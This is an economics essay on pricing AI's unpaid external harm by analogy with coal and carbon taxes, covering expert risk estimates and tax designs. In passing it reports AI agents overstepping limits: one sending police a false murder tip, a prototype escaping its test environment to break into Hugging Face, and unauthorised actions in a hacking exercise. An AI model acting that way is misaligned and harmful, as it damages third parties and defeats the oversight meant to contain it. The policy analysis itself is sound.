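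The federal government has gone a little further. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The White House then ordered leading developers to disclose such incidents at once and help the affected organisations repair any damage (Kahn 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*). Help with repairs is a payment in kind, but it covers only incidents a developer knows about. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September, sets no penalties.

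Lawmakers have also considered increasing AI developers' liability, then dropped the proposals. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California traded away liability provisions before passing its law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal of a proposed European directive on AI liability. American politicians have since drafted a bill that would make it easier for victims to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

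California's decision bears on James's objection to the IMF's method, because the legislature considered a charge. That makes the uncharged harm look more like a deliberate policy than an oversight, though the policy isn't necessarily wrong. In any case, the charge is well short of the full cost. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports that other safety-critical industries have mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, and finds the equivalents for AI "nascent or absent".

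### The first developer and the second

A tonne of carbon dioxide does nearly the same damage whoever emits it, so a thousand similar cars do about a thousand times as much climate damage as one. Some harm from AI may follow a similar pattern. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model the harm to other people as proportional to the number of users. That is a reasonable approximation for fraud if a fixed share of users are swindlers.

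The subsidy category fits less well for the danger from new abilities. James Lester raised this objection on an online forum, in response to a proposal to tax the training of large models. He argued that the first company to reach a new level of capability adds a lot of risk, while later companies with similar models add less. In his view, the risk depends mainly on a model's size "relative to the state of the art". He called this an intuition and said he might change his mind.

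Suppose two developers each use 100 units of computing power to train equally capable models. The first adds $900 million of expected harm and the second adds $100 million. The government charges both developers $5 million per unit to cover the $1 billion total.

| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to others | $900 million | $100 million |
| Charge at $5 million per unit | $500 million | $500 million |
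| Profit before the charge | $700 million | $300 million |
| Is the model worth training? | No | Yes |
| Does the developer train it? | Yes | No |

If profit measures all the benefits, the charge leads both developers to the wrong decision. The first goes ahead although the harm exceeds the profit, because the charge is $400 million too low, while the second gives up a worthwhile project because the charge is $400 million too high.

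Lester's objection has limits. If a charge stopped the first developer, the second would become the first, and its model would then do more harm. The leader adds only the harm from an ability arriving sooner than it otherwise would. A close follower can also do harm by making the leader hurry. In Gan's scenario, a third competitor raises the risk of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent, because each company then puts half of its computing power, instead of 11 percent, into making models more capable.

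The harm a model adds also depends on how its developer releases it. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) write that harm from electricity demand grows with use, while nobody can reverse the unrestricted release of a powerful model without safeguards. A follower that lets anyone download such a model could add more harm than a leader that keeps a similar one private.

Gan's model includes both patterns. Some of the danger builds up with each month a dangerous AI model is in use, and the rest comes with each increase in capability. Only the first kind resembles smoke from a power station. The baseline scenario assumes that the two contribute equally when the companies race at full speed.

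A charge can vary from unit to unit. A proposal on Lawfare, a website on law and national security, would have AI companies share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them could not pay for. Each company's share would depend on its estimated riskiness, based on factors such as computing power, model size and revenue, so a large developer would pay more than a small one. But none of these three factors shows which developer reached a capability first.

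### When a criminal chooses the harm

Coal does its damage when customers burn it as the seller intended, and every customer adds to that damage without meaning any harm. Using an AI model for fraud is more like using petrol for arson. IMF staff do not count arson in the external cost of petrol, but they do count road accidents, which also depend on how customers behave.

There are reasons for that difference. Road accidents come with ordinary driving, and their number rises fairly predictably with traffic. Arson needs very little petrol, and an arsonist who couldn't buy any could use something else. AI misuse partly resembles both. A developer with millions of customers can expect some of them to be criminals, much as an oil company can expect crashes. But some criminals would manage almost as well without the model, so the developer adds little to the harm they do.

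Misuse can be an external cost of AI even if the developer is not to blame for the crime. Faivre and Cen list cyberattacks among AI's possible externalities because the costs fall mainly on victims and institutions, and developers don't fully count those costs when deciding whether to release a model and who may use it. Suppose a $50,000 filter would prevent $1 million of fraud. The fraudsters are to blame for the whole loss, but punishment won't deter them if the police can't find them. The developer could still prevent the loss by adding the filter, but it has too little reason to do so if it pays for none of the loss.

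Coase would have asked whether someone else could prevent the fraud for less. If banks could stop it with $10,000 of extra phone calls, charging the developer might lead to a more expensive remedy. The external cost would be just as large, but it would be a weaker reason to charge the developer.

Opinion leans towards holding developers at least partly responsible. Experts in the *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* survey placed primary responsibility for most of the risks on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. American senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Courts may be less willing than economists to hold developers responsible for harm that a criminal chose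 to cause.

### Benefits to people who do not pay

Even if AI does far more good than harm, as its supporters can argue, only benefits to people outside the sale could offset a charge for harm to outsiders. Most of the good may go to customers, who already take it into account when they buy. If a $20 service saves a business $100, the business buys it for the $80 gain. Some benefits do reach outsiders, such as those from software that AI has helped repair, and Pigou gave the spread of knowledge as an example of a benefit that prices leave out.

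Large benefits to outsiders still don't excuse a harm that the developer could prevent without reducing those benefits. Suppose a model brings outsiders $10 billion of benefits and $1 billion of harm. A $20 million filter would prevent $200 million of the harm and leave the benefits unchanged. Society would gain $180 million from the filter, but the developer would save $20 million by leaving it out.

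Jones has studied both whether AI is worth its risks overall and how much to spend on reducing them. He reports finding in earlier work that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. His 2025 paper assumes that AI will be developed and finds that, in most of its scenarios, the optimal spending on making it safer is at least 1 percent of GDP a year. These results are compatible because a technology can be worth having even if it is less safe than it should be.

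The reply about benefits is stronger when the same activity produces both the harm and the benefit and they can't be separated. Suppose that each use of an AI service costs $10 to supply, sells for $10, and causes $3 of harm to some outsiders and $5 of benefit to others. A customer who values it at $12 will buy it, and society gains $4, which is the customer's $12 plus the $5 benefit, minus the $3 harm and the $10 supply cost. If a $3 tax raises the price to $13, the customer stops buying and the $4 is lost. Because the benefit to outsiders exceeds the harm, the government should, if anything, encourage this use, but a tax based on the harm alone would discourage it.

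A broad tax on AI could easily make this mistake. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on a poor proxy for harm can burden beneficial activity. In Gan's model, serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer all use the same supply of chips, so a tax on all computing power would also raise the cost of safety research. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh argues that the problem is the mix of innovation, not innovation itself. Markets reward companies more for dangerous capabilities than for defences against them, so a charge that treated both alike would leave the imbalance in place.

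### A verdict for each kind of harm

The subsidy category fits accidents best, especially when a developer's own agent harms a stranger. It partly fits misuse, and for systemic harm it fits the industry as a whole better than any one company.

| | Accident harm | Misuse harm | Systemic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cost fall on outsiders? | Yes, unless the victim is a customer | Yes, in most cases | Yes, almost entirely |
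| What do developers pay now? | Some repairs, and damages if a victim proves carelessness | Very little | Almost nothing beyond the cost of safety duties |
| Does harm grow with output? | With the number of agents at work, including in tests, but not for a catastrophe | Partly with use, with a jump when a dangerous model is free to download | Mainly with the abilities of the best models |
| Who causes it? | Usually the developer, sometimes with a tester or user | The criminal, with the developer's help | Many developers, attackers and sellers of weak software |
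| Does the category fit? | Well | For the part that developers could prevent or that their models add | For the industry as a whole |

A developer can harm strangers with a model it never releases, so sales are not necessarily the right measure of output, even if the subsidy category fits accidents well.

### What the word would wrongly suggest

When AI developers don't pay for harm they cause, there is no tax break or similar support for a government to withdraw, though people who hear the word "subsidy" will probably picture public money. Some parts of the industry do receive such support. Ohio and Utah, for example, have moved to limit their incentives for data centres or attach conditions to them.

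Savage and colleagues list external costs among "off-budget" subsidies, which do not appear in national accounts as government spending. They warn that measuring them is complex and sometimes impossible. For Indian coal, the IMF's figures at least give a range of $11 to $14 per gigajoule. No comparable figure exists for an AI model, and calling its unpriced harm a subsidy could lead readers to think someone has calculated one.

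The word "subsidy" can also mislead because developers do not receive what the victims lose. Hugging Face's losses did not become OpenAI's income. OpenAI had saved the cost of sealing its test environment properly, which may have been much smaller than those losses.

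## Can the unpaid cost of AI risk be measured?

The IMF staff's range of $11 to $14 per gigajoule for Indian coal comes from a long calculation that converts chimney emissions into a dollar amount. Energy economists have worked on such calculations for decades, but their estimates of climate damage still differ more than twentyfold. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI, but the energy method shows which steps would work for AI and which would fail.

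### From the chimney to a sum of money

For air pollution, Black and colleagues start with emissions factors, the amounts of fine particles, sulphur dioxide and other pollutants released per unit of fuel. They then estimate how much of this pollution people inhale by averaging the results of two methods. One uses detailed population maps to estimate how much of a plant's smoke people inhale at different distances. The other uses a simplified model of the atmosphere that accounts for weather and terrain. Finally, they use medical studies to link the extra particles to extra deaths from heart disease, lung disease and other conditions.

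The last step is to value the deaths. Black and colleagues value each death avoided at $6 million in the average advanced country, based on a review of nearly 300 studies, and adjust this figure for income elsewhere. Suppose a power station burns 10 million gigajoules of coal a year and its smoke causes ten deaths. The damage is $60 million, or $6 per gigajoule. Nobody can identify the ten people, because each of them might have fallen ill anyway. The method still works because so many people breathe polluted air that researchers can see death rates rise with exposure.

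Carbon dioxide does its damage over centuries. The social cost of carbon is the value today of all the harm that one more tonne of carbon dioxide will do. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, calculate it in four steps:

1. They project population, income and emissions as far as 2300.
2. A climate model converts the emissions into temperatures and sea levels.
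3. Damage functions, which are formulas that relate climate to losses, give the cost in deaths, harvests, energy use and coastal damage.
4. They discount future losses, so that a dollar lost in 2100 counts for less than a dollar lost today.

The social cost of carbon dioxide is the damage from a small extra pulse of emissions in 2020, divided by the number of tonnes in the pulse. Rennert and colleagues ran the calculation 10,000 times with different inputs. The average was $185 per tonne, and 90 percent of the results fell between $44 and $413. Temperature-related deaths account for $90 of the average and agriculture for $84. Sea-level rise adds only $2, partly because coastal regions in the model adapt optimally.

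### Fifty dollars a tonne, or twelve hundred

The $85 per tonne that Black and colleagues use is the carbon price that, according to economic models, would limit warming to 2°C at the lowest cost. They considered using the social cost of carbon, which estimates the damage a tonne does, but called the estimates contentious. The $85 price equals that damage only if the 2°C target is set at the right level. *Large-Scale Carbon Removal Will Create Public Health, Economic, and Climate Trade-Offs* also distinguishes a carbon price that meets a target from the harm a tonne does.

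Estimates of the damage fall on both sides of $85 per tonne. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) applies the 2023 version of DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate, and estimates $66 per tonne under current policies and $50 if governments adopt the policy with the greatest net benefit. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) estimates more than $1,200. Richard Tol's *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon (v2026.1)* contains 14,884 estimates from 528 papers. A minority of very high estimates pulls the average up to $411 per tonne of carbon, or about $112 per tonne of carbon dioxide, but the most common values are between $14 and $20.

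Earth911's *The Price Tag on a Ton of Carbon* reports that the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a high value, $190 a ton, in 2023. In May 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting money values on greenhouse gas emissions in nearly all cases.

| Estimate | Dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Barrage and Nordhaus | 50 to 66 | Damage from 2020 emissions |
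| Black and colleagues | 85 | Price in 2024 that fits a 2°C limit |
| Tol, average of published estimates | 112 | Damage from 2025 emissions |
| Rennert and colleagues | 185 | Damage from 2020 emissions |
| EPA, 2023 | 190 | Damage from 2020 emissions |
| Bilal and Känzig | More than 1,200 | Damage, including the effect of global extremes |

For Indian coal, the implicit subsidy would be about $8 to $11 per gigajoule at $50 per tonne, and almost $120 per gigajoule at $1,200 per tonne. These figures ignore small differences in the value of the dollar.

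### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the discount rate. A loss of $1,000 a century from now counts as $370 today at a rate of 1 percent, $138 at 2 percent and $8 at 5 percent. In DICE, lowering the rate from 5 percent to 1 percent raises the cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 from $32 to $485. Models that use the same rate can agree quite well. At 2 percent, Barrage and Nordhaus get $176 and Rennert and colleagues get $185. The disagreement is therefore partly about ethics and interest rates, which better climate science can't resolve.

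The damage function also matters. With one three times as severe as their own, which put losses at 9 percent of output at 3°C of warming, Barrage and Nordhaus got $124 per tonne. Earlier studies mostly compared a country's past output with its own temperature. Bilal and Känzig got a much higher cost per tonne by using the world's average temperature, which is more closely associated with extreme weather. They found that 1°C of warming eventually lowers world output by more than 20 percent.

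Other researchers have raised their estimates by counting harm that earlier work left out. Burke, Zahid and Diffenbaugh (2026) put the damage from a tonne emitted in 1990 at $180 by 2020, with another $1,840 to come by 2100. Their estimate of the damage from the oil company Saudi Aramco's emissions grew nearly fivefold when they included the lasting effects of hot years, according to Stanford University's *Past greenhouse gas emissions will cost global economy trillions* (2026). Their estimates still leave out the loss of species and of cultural homelands. *With the ocean included, the social cost of carbon doubles* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that another group roughly doubled the social cost of carbon by counting harm to the ocean.

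The estimated cost also depends on whose losses are counted, so a government that considers only its own citizens will get a smaller figure from the same science. *Large-Scale Carbon Removal* uses figures of $29 to $79 per tonne for damage within the United States alone, well below the global estimates from similar methods.

### Weitzman and the fat tail

A more basic objection is that the average damage may be infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman developed this argument, known as the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). It concerns the tail of a probability distribution, meaning the small chances of extreme outcomes. These chances shrink very quickly as outcomes get worse in a thin-tailed distribution, but slowly in a fat-tailed one.

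Weitzman argued that extreme events are so rare that the data cannot show how widely outcomes vary. Allowing for that ignorance produces fat tails, meaning that extremes are more likely than they would otherwise seem. He assumed a 5 percent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, but called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

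*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) illustrates the argument with two distributions that give nearly the same chance of warming above 4.5°C but differ widely at higher temperatures.

| Chance of warming of at least | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 6°C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

In Pindyck's example, consumption falls to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level when warming is T degrees. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less, so its value rises to (1 + T)² times what it is today, which is 121 times at 10°C and 441 times at 20°C. Pindyck finds the dollar's expected value by averaging over all possible temperatures, weighting each by its probability. With the thin tail, the average is 13 times today's value. With the fat tail, it is infinite because the dollar's value grows faster than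 the probability falls. Society should then give up nearly all its income for even a slight reduction in warming.

Pindyck doesn't think anyone should take that conclusion literally, because the value of a dollar cannot become infinite. Near-total ruin would mean mass death, and economists can assign a very large but finite value to that. If the dollar's value stops rising at 10°C, the expected value in his example is almost the same with the fat tail (about 12.8) as with the thin one (about 12.7). If it stops rising at 20°C, the fat tail gives about 21 and the thin tail about 13. The result is finite, but it depends on where the economist sets the limit.

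Weitzman had anticipated this. To get a finite answer, he introduced something like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole, and wrote that it was "presumably very big". Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and people's preferences. These replies show that expected damage need not be infinite, but the probabilities are still missing, and Pindyck knew of no data that could show which distribution was right.

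The White House budget office drew a different conclusion from the uncertainty. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) told agencies that the uncertainties in valuing emissions were "too great" and that a dollar figure would mislead the public. Clark is right that a precise number can make a poorly supported estimate look reliable. But when an agency adds up costs and benefits in dollars, leaving out emissions has the same effect as valuing them at zero, which is below almost every published estimate.

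Disputed numbers can still be enough to answer some questions. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that the world's average carbon price is about $6 per tonne. The lowest estimate in the table above is $50, so emitters pay too little by every estimate there.

### The same steps for AI

An equivalent calculation for AI is difficult because there is no unit of emission. Developers can measure computing power, users or the number of agents at work, but none of these has a stable relationship to harm, whereas a gigajoule of coal releases the same amount of carbon from one year to the next. The closest equivalent to an emissions factor may be the rate of bad runs in AISI's hacking exercise, which was 10 out of 122, or about 8 percent. But that rate applied only to particular models in an unusual set-up. Other instructions would have produced a different rate, and developers often replace a model within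 months.

Exposure is also difficult to measure. Researchers can identify who is exposed to smoke by mapping who lives downwind. An AI agent that can break into computers could expose everyone who runs vulnerable software, and that group changes whenever someone installs a patch. A criminal using the agent will also look for the weakest target, so researchers would have to predict the criminal's choices as well as the model's abilities.

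Estimating the link between exposure and harm requires many events, and there have been no AI catastrophes. Ten years without one would still be consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a risk as high as 26 percent a year. Even that calculation assumes the risk stays constant, which is unlikely while the models keep getting more capable.

Some harm arrives late or stays hidden, as the Medicare breach did for almost three months. Climate damage also arrives late, but researchers can measure each tonne of carbon dioxide when it is emitted and predict its effect on temperature. A stolen password or hidden software flaw leaves nothing comparable to measure.

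The last step, putting a money value on the harm, transfers best to AI, because these calculations assign the same cost to a death or a repair whether air pollution or software caused it. Economists pricing AI risk have therefore tended to start with the value of life and assume a probability of harm.

### What Jones's calculation measures

Charles Jones's 2025 calculation estimates the unpaid cost of AI risk. He values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000. That is more than a year's output per American, about $85,000, but spending it would protect all of a person's remaining years. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests that spending 5 to 10 percent of income each year could be appropriate, before accounting for how effective the spending is.

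Jones compares AI risk with Covid-19. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output by limiting their activity. He admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount.

He also gives a rough formula for the share of output worth spending on safety:

share spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

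Here a life is valued at $10 million, about 180 times a year's consumption of $56,000. The risk is 1 percent, and Jones supposes that raising spending by 1 percent lowers it by 0.01 percent of its level. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, so a country should spend a little under 2 percent of its output on reducing the risk.

The full model has more generous assumptions about effectiveness. In its baseline, the danger arrives in ten years, money can remove at most half of it, and spending one whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. People care only about their own lives. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade. Jones changed one assumption at a time:

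| Assumption | Best yearly spending, percent of output |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3 |
| Danger is 20 years away | 10.2 |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5 |

Jones ran 10 million simulations that varied several inputs together, with the risk anywhere from zero to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was at least 1 percent of output in about 65 percent of the simulations, and zero in a third of them because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. When the risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

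Jones's figures estimate how much it is worth spending on safety, not the size of an implicit subsidy. If no safety measure could reduce a large danger, his answer would be zero, even though the expected cost to everyone else would be enormous. The unpaid cost depends on the harm and on how much victims can recover. Both calculations need a probability, and Jones based his on judgement.

### The range of expert estimates

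His 1 percent is lower than many AI researchers' estimates. Jones cites a 2024 paper by Katja Grace and colleagues, who surveyed more than 2,500 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The respondents' median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, and the averages were above 10 percent.

People with a record of accurate forecasting have been less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, these "superforecasters" gave a median chance of about 0.4 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI specialists gave 3 percent. Extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe, which accounts for some of the gap with the survey. Both the tournament and the survey came before the models and accidents of 2026.

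It is hard to know which group to believe. The specialists know the technology better, but people who expect AI to be powerful may be more likely to enter the field. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions answered within a year or two, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. Averaging the two groups' estimates would not make the result any better founded.

### One disaster, priced eight ways

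The effect of this disagreement is easiest to see in an example. Suppose an AI system causes a disaster that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the damage is $10 trillion. The developer is worth $1 trillion, and suppose the victims recover all of it. The calculation is:

annual unpaid cost = yearly probability × (damage − sum recoverable)

The unpaid damage is $9 trillion. Experts usually give a probability for a long period, so spreading it over the years requires an assumption. The table divides the probability evenly over 20 years or a century.

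| Total probability | Annual unpaid cost, spread over 20 years | Annual unpaid cost, spread over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $1.8 billion | $0.36 billion |
| 1% | $4.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 5% | $22.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 10% | $45 billion | $9 billion |

The highest answer is 125 times the lowest, while the range for a tonne of carbon, from $50 to $1,200, is a factor of 24. The table uses the experts' range of probabilities to show how much the answer depends on them. The experts were asked about something far worse than a million deaths, so the chance of this smaller disaster might be higher than any of their estimates.

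The amount victims could recover hardly matters at this scale. The developer's shares would probably collapse after such a disaster, but even if victims recovered nothing, the annual unpaid cost would rise by only a ninth. The amount matters much more for smaller accidents. A $1 trillion company that paid in full for $100 billion of damage would leave no unpaid cost.

The choice of disaster affects the estimate most. If everyone died, and each life were valued at a tenth of the American figure, the damage would be $8,000 trillion, and none of it could be recovered. The same probabilities then give an annual cost of between $320 billion and $40 trillion. The implicit subsidy to fossil fuels, at $6.7 trillion, is well within that range. Someone could show that the AI subsidy is trivial, or that it is the largest in the world, without making an arithmetical mistake.

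Weitzman's problem is therefore worse here than in climate economics, where researchers at least have physical limits on warming and a record of past temperatures to work from. Even if researchers agreed on a probability for AI, a government could not set the right charge from it, because a Pigouvian tax is based on the extra risk from one more unit of activity, and these estimates are for AI as a whole.

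### Losses that can be priced now

Smaller, more frequent harms are much easier to measure. Banks and police forces record fraud losses, and a company that suffers a data breach knows what it paid to investigate, rebuild its systems and warn its customers. The main uncertainty is how much AI added to the losses. Suppose a country records $2 billion of fraud in which the swindlers used AI. If AI was responsible for between a tenth and half of that loss, it added between $200 million and $1 billion. That fivefold range is wide, but investigators could narrow it by studying a few hundred cases closely.

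Some of the numbers are missing only because nobody has published them. Hugging Face could add up what the July break-in cost it, and OpenAI could disclose what it has paid, if anything. The difference would measure the unpaid accident harm in that one case. Leaked personal data is harder to value because the victims may never learn whether anyone used it.

A disaster can be rare and still be priced. The study *Pandemic risk* estimates the expected losses from future pandemics at 0.6 percent of global income a year. That estimate is uncertain, but past pandemics give researchers some idea of how often they occur and how many people they kill. AI catastrophes have no such history, which also makes them difficult for insurers to cover.

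An account of AI's unpaid costs should give a monetary figure for fraud, break-ins and repairs, with a range for the share caused by AI. It should list catastrophic scenarios separately, with the probabilities people give them. Adding the two together would obscure which part of the total had been measured.

### Monitors for chimneys and for agents

Regulators can measure some pollution at the chimney. Black and colleagues consider a fee on those emissions the most efficient policy for power stations and factories. For governments that lack the capacity to monitor chimneys, they suggest taxing coal at a default rate, with a rebate for any firm that can prove its emissions are lower. The rebate gives firms a reason to install their own monitors.

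Something similar might work for the more frequent AI accidents. A regulator could assume a high rate of unauthorised actions and accept a lower one from developers that let outsiders check their records. It would need to know how many times agents ran as well as how many of those runs involved unauthorised actions. An incident register that recorded only ten bad runs would not show whether they came from 122 runs, which is a high rate, or from 10 million, which would be a very low one. Useful reports would also give the cost to the victim, the date of the incident and the date somebody noticed it. Reports of near misses would add many more events to learn from.

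A developer that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than a careless one, so the number of reports may depend more on how thorough the search was than on how great the danger is. A pollution monitor in a chimney doesn't have this problem. For AI, outside assessors can reduce the problem by searching the records themselves. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

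METR's review of Anthropic's agents is more like the work of a resident inspector than a chimney monitor. A monitor takes the same reading at every plant, in units that regulators can add up and tax. METR's staff have to decide what to read and whether an agent's behaviour was dangerous, and another team might judge it differently. Six people also can't read everything that Anthropic's agents do. But they may notice things that no instrument would detect, such as a test environment that an agent could escape or an incident that the company has classed as harmless.

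If assessors at several developers used the same definitions to count agents' escapes from test environments for a few years, they could show whether the rate per million runs was rising or falling. Economists could price those escapes from the repair bills. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, they would still have to assume how often a small escape turns into a very large one, and no escape has yet done so.

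## Would a tax on expected or actual harm work for AI?

To set a Pigouvian tax, a government needs an estimate of the harm and a tax base, which is the quantity it taxes. It also has to choose whether to collect the tax before or after any harm occurs. An ex-ante charge, such as a carbon tax, depends on the expected harm, while an ex-post charge equals the harm that occurred.

### What to tax

The best tax base is whatever does the damage. Fullerton (2001) points out that a Pigouvian tax applies to the pollutant, not to the polluter's output. A tax on smoke gives a power station a reason to fit a scrubber, while a tax on electricity does not, because the station owes the same amount with or without one.

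Carbon dioxide is an exception, because emissions can be predicted so well from the fuel that a government can tax the fuel instead. Black and colleagues find that carbon damage from coal varies only between $7.90 and $8.30 per gigajoule across countries. The government can collect the tax as fuels enter the economy after processing, without inspecting chimneys. Soot and sulphur emissions depend on a plant's equipment as well as its fuel, so a fuel tax works less well for them.

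A petrol tax is even less suited to road accidents, because fuel-efficient and electric cars can crash too. Black and colleagues calculate that when petrol becomes more expensive, only about 32 percent of the fall in its use comes from less driving. If accidents cost other people 50 cents for each litre burned, the right petrol tax for accidents is then only 16 cents a litre. Pay-as-you-drive insurance would work better because its premium rises with the distance driven.

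Computing power is probably the easiest tax base to measure for AI, since training a leading model takes many specialised chips in large data centres. A tax on it would also cover tests and unreleased models, which caused the accidents of 2026. But a developer would pay the same tax whether or not it sealed its test environment, just as a power station pays the same electricity tax with or without a scrubber.

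A tax on computing power could make AI less safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of computing power affects competitors developing a dangerous technology. According to *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the work, the effect for identical competitors depends on whether a larger budget improves safety or performance more. Suppose that doubling all spending doubles performance and triples safety. A tax that halves spending then cuts performance by half but safety by two thirds, and the technology becomes more dangerous. The tax has the opposite effect if extra money improves safety less than performance, and nobody knows which case describes AI.

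Training data is another possible tax base. A government could set the tax in proportion to the amount of data multiplied by the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. If a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 terabytes of data owed $1 billion, a medical model with 1 million parameters and 10 gigabytes would owe $10. Small, specialised models would owe little, but all data would count equally, even though a few gigabytes of hacking exercises may add more danger than terabytes of novels.

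A sales tax would have raised nothing from the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to sell it. It would also miss open models that people download for free. Tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, are a better measure of use, and a government could count those that a developer uses internally. A token tax might roughly fit harms that grow with use, such as fraud. However, the tax would be the same on a thousand tokens of homework as on a thousand tokens of fraudulent email, and nobody counts the tokens that a downloaded model uses.

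Sales or tokens may be reasonable tax bases for other purposes, such as raising money for displaced workers, because a tax with that aim doesn't need to track break-ins. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, reports that Senators Bernie Sanders and Mark Kelly and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have advocated taxes on AI, and it links such proposals to fears about jobs and the wider economy. Faivre and Cen also argue that Pigouvian correction is not the only reason to tax AI.

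The closest equivalent to pay-as-you-drive insurance would be a charge for each run of an AI agent, with a higher rate for riskier conditions such as open internet access with the filters off. A developer could then lower its bill by testing more safely. The regulator would have to know how much riskier those conditions are, but developers alone now hold most of the records.

### A default charge with rebates

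Black and colleagues' default tax on coal, with rebates for cleaner firms, deals with a similar shortage of information. Suppose the default charge is $6 per gigajoule and a plant burns 10 million gigajoules of coal a year, so it owes $60 million. The firm spends $20 million a year on a scrubber to reduce the plant's emissions and a monitor to measure them, and the readings show that the plant does only $1.20 of damage per gigajoule. The firm gets a rebate of $48 million, which leaves it $28 million better off after equipment costs.

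Once the cleaner plants have installed monitors to claim the rebate, the government can infer that those still paying the default tax are dirtier on average, which justifies raising the default. The higher default gives the next-cleanest plants a reason to install monitors too.

An AI regulator might assume that agents commit one break-in per million runs. If each break-in does $5 million of harm, the default charge would be $5 per run, and a developer with 10 million runs would owe $50 million. Suppose outside assessors search the developer's records and find no break-ins. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 10 million runs without a break-in show that the true rate is below about 0.3 per million. The regulator could then cut the charge to $1.50 per run and refund $35 million.

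A smaller developer would find this harder. With one million clean runs, it could show only that its rate is below about three per million. That limit is higher than the default, so the developer would get no refund even if its agents were as safe as the larger developer's. The regulator could let small developers pool their records if they use the same model and safeguards. It could also accept evidence from near misses, which are more common than break-ins, if it knew how often one leads to the other.

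Developers would also have a reason to pad their records with harmless runs. A developer could have its agents add up columns of figures a million times and report these as clean runs, whereas a coal plant can't make its smoke look cleaner by burning more coal. Assessors would have to compare similar runs, for example by counting only those in which an agent had the skill and the opportunity to break into something.

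No record of this kind could justify a rebate for catastrophic risk. Three billion runs without a disaster would show that the risk was below one in a billion per run, but only for the models used in those runs, and the next model might have abilities that none of them had.

### Feebates and tax credits

Black and colleagues suggest feebates, among other policies, where voters will not accept higher fuel prices. A feebate charges firms that do worse than a benchmark and pays firms that do better. Suppose the benchmark is one break-in per million runs, and each break-in is priced at $5 million. A developer with a proven rate of 1.5 per million would pay $2.50 per run, and one with a rate of 0.5 would receive $2.50. Either developer would still gain $5 million by preventing one more break-in, as under a full tax. But a developer at the benchmark would pay nothing, so its customers would have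 no reason to use fewer agents. This is why economists consider feebates less efficient than taxes.

A feebate needs the same measurements as a rebate, but a tax credit for safety research does not, because it rewards what developers spend regardless of what the spending achieves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) proposed a 25 percent credit for AI security research and responsible development. The advocacy group complained that OpenAI had disbanded a safety research team within a year and had reportedly rushed the safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model to stay ahead of competitors. To qualify for the credit, a company would have to spend more than in the previous year and publish its findings, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025).

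Suppose a developer spent $100 million on such research last year and spends $110 million this year. If the credit applies to the whole amount, the government gives up $27.5 million, even though the developer might have spent the extra $10 million anyway. That is more likely because the eight research areas that Americans for Responsible Innovation would support include security and data privacy, which companies already fund to keep their customers.

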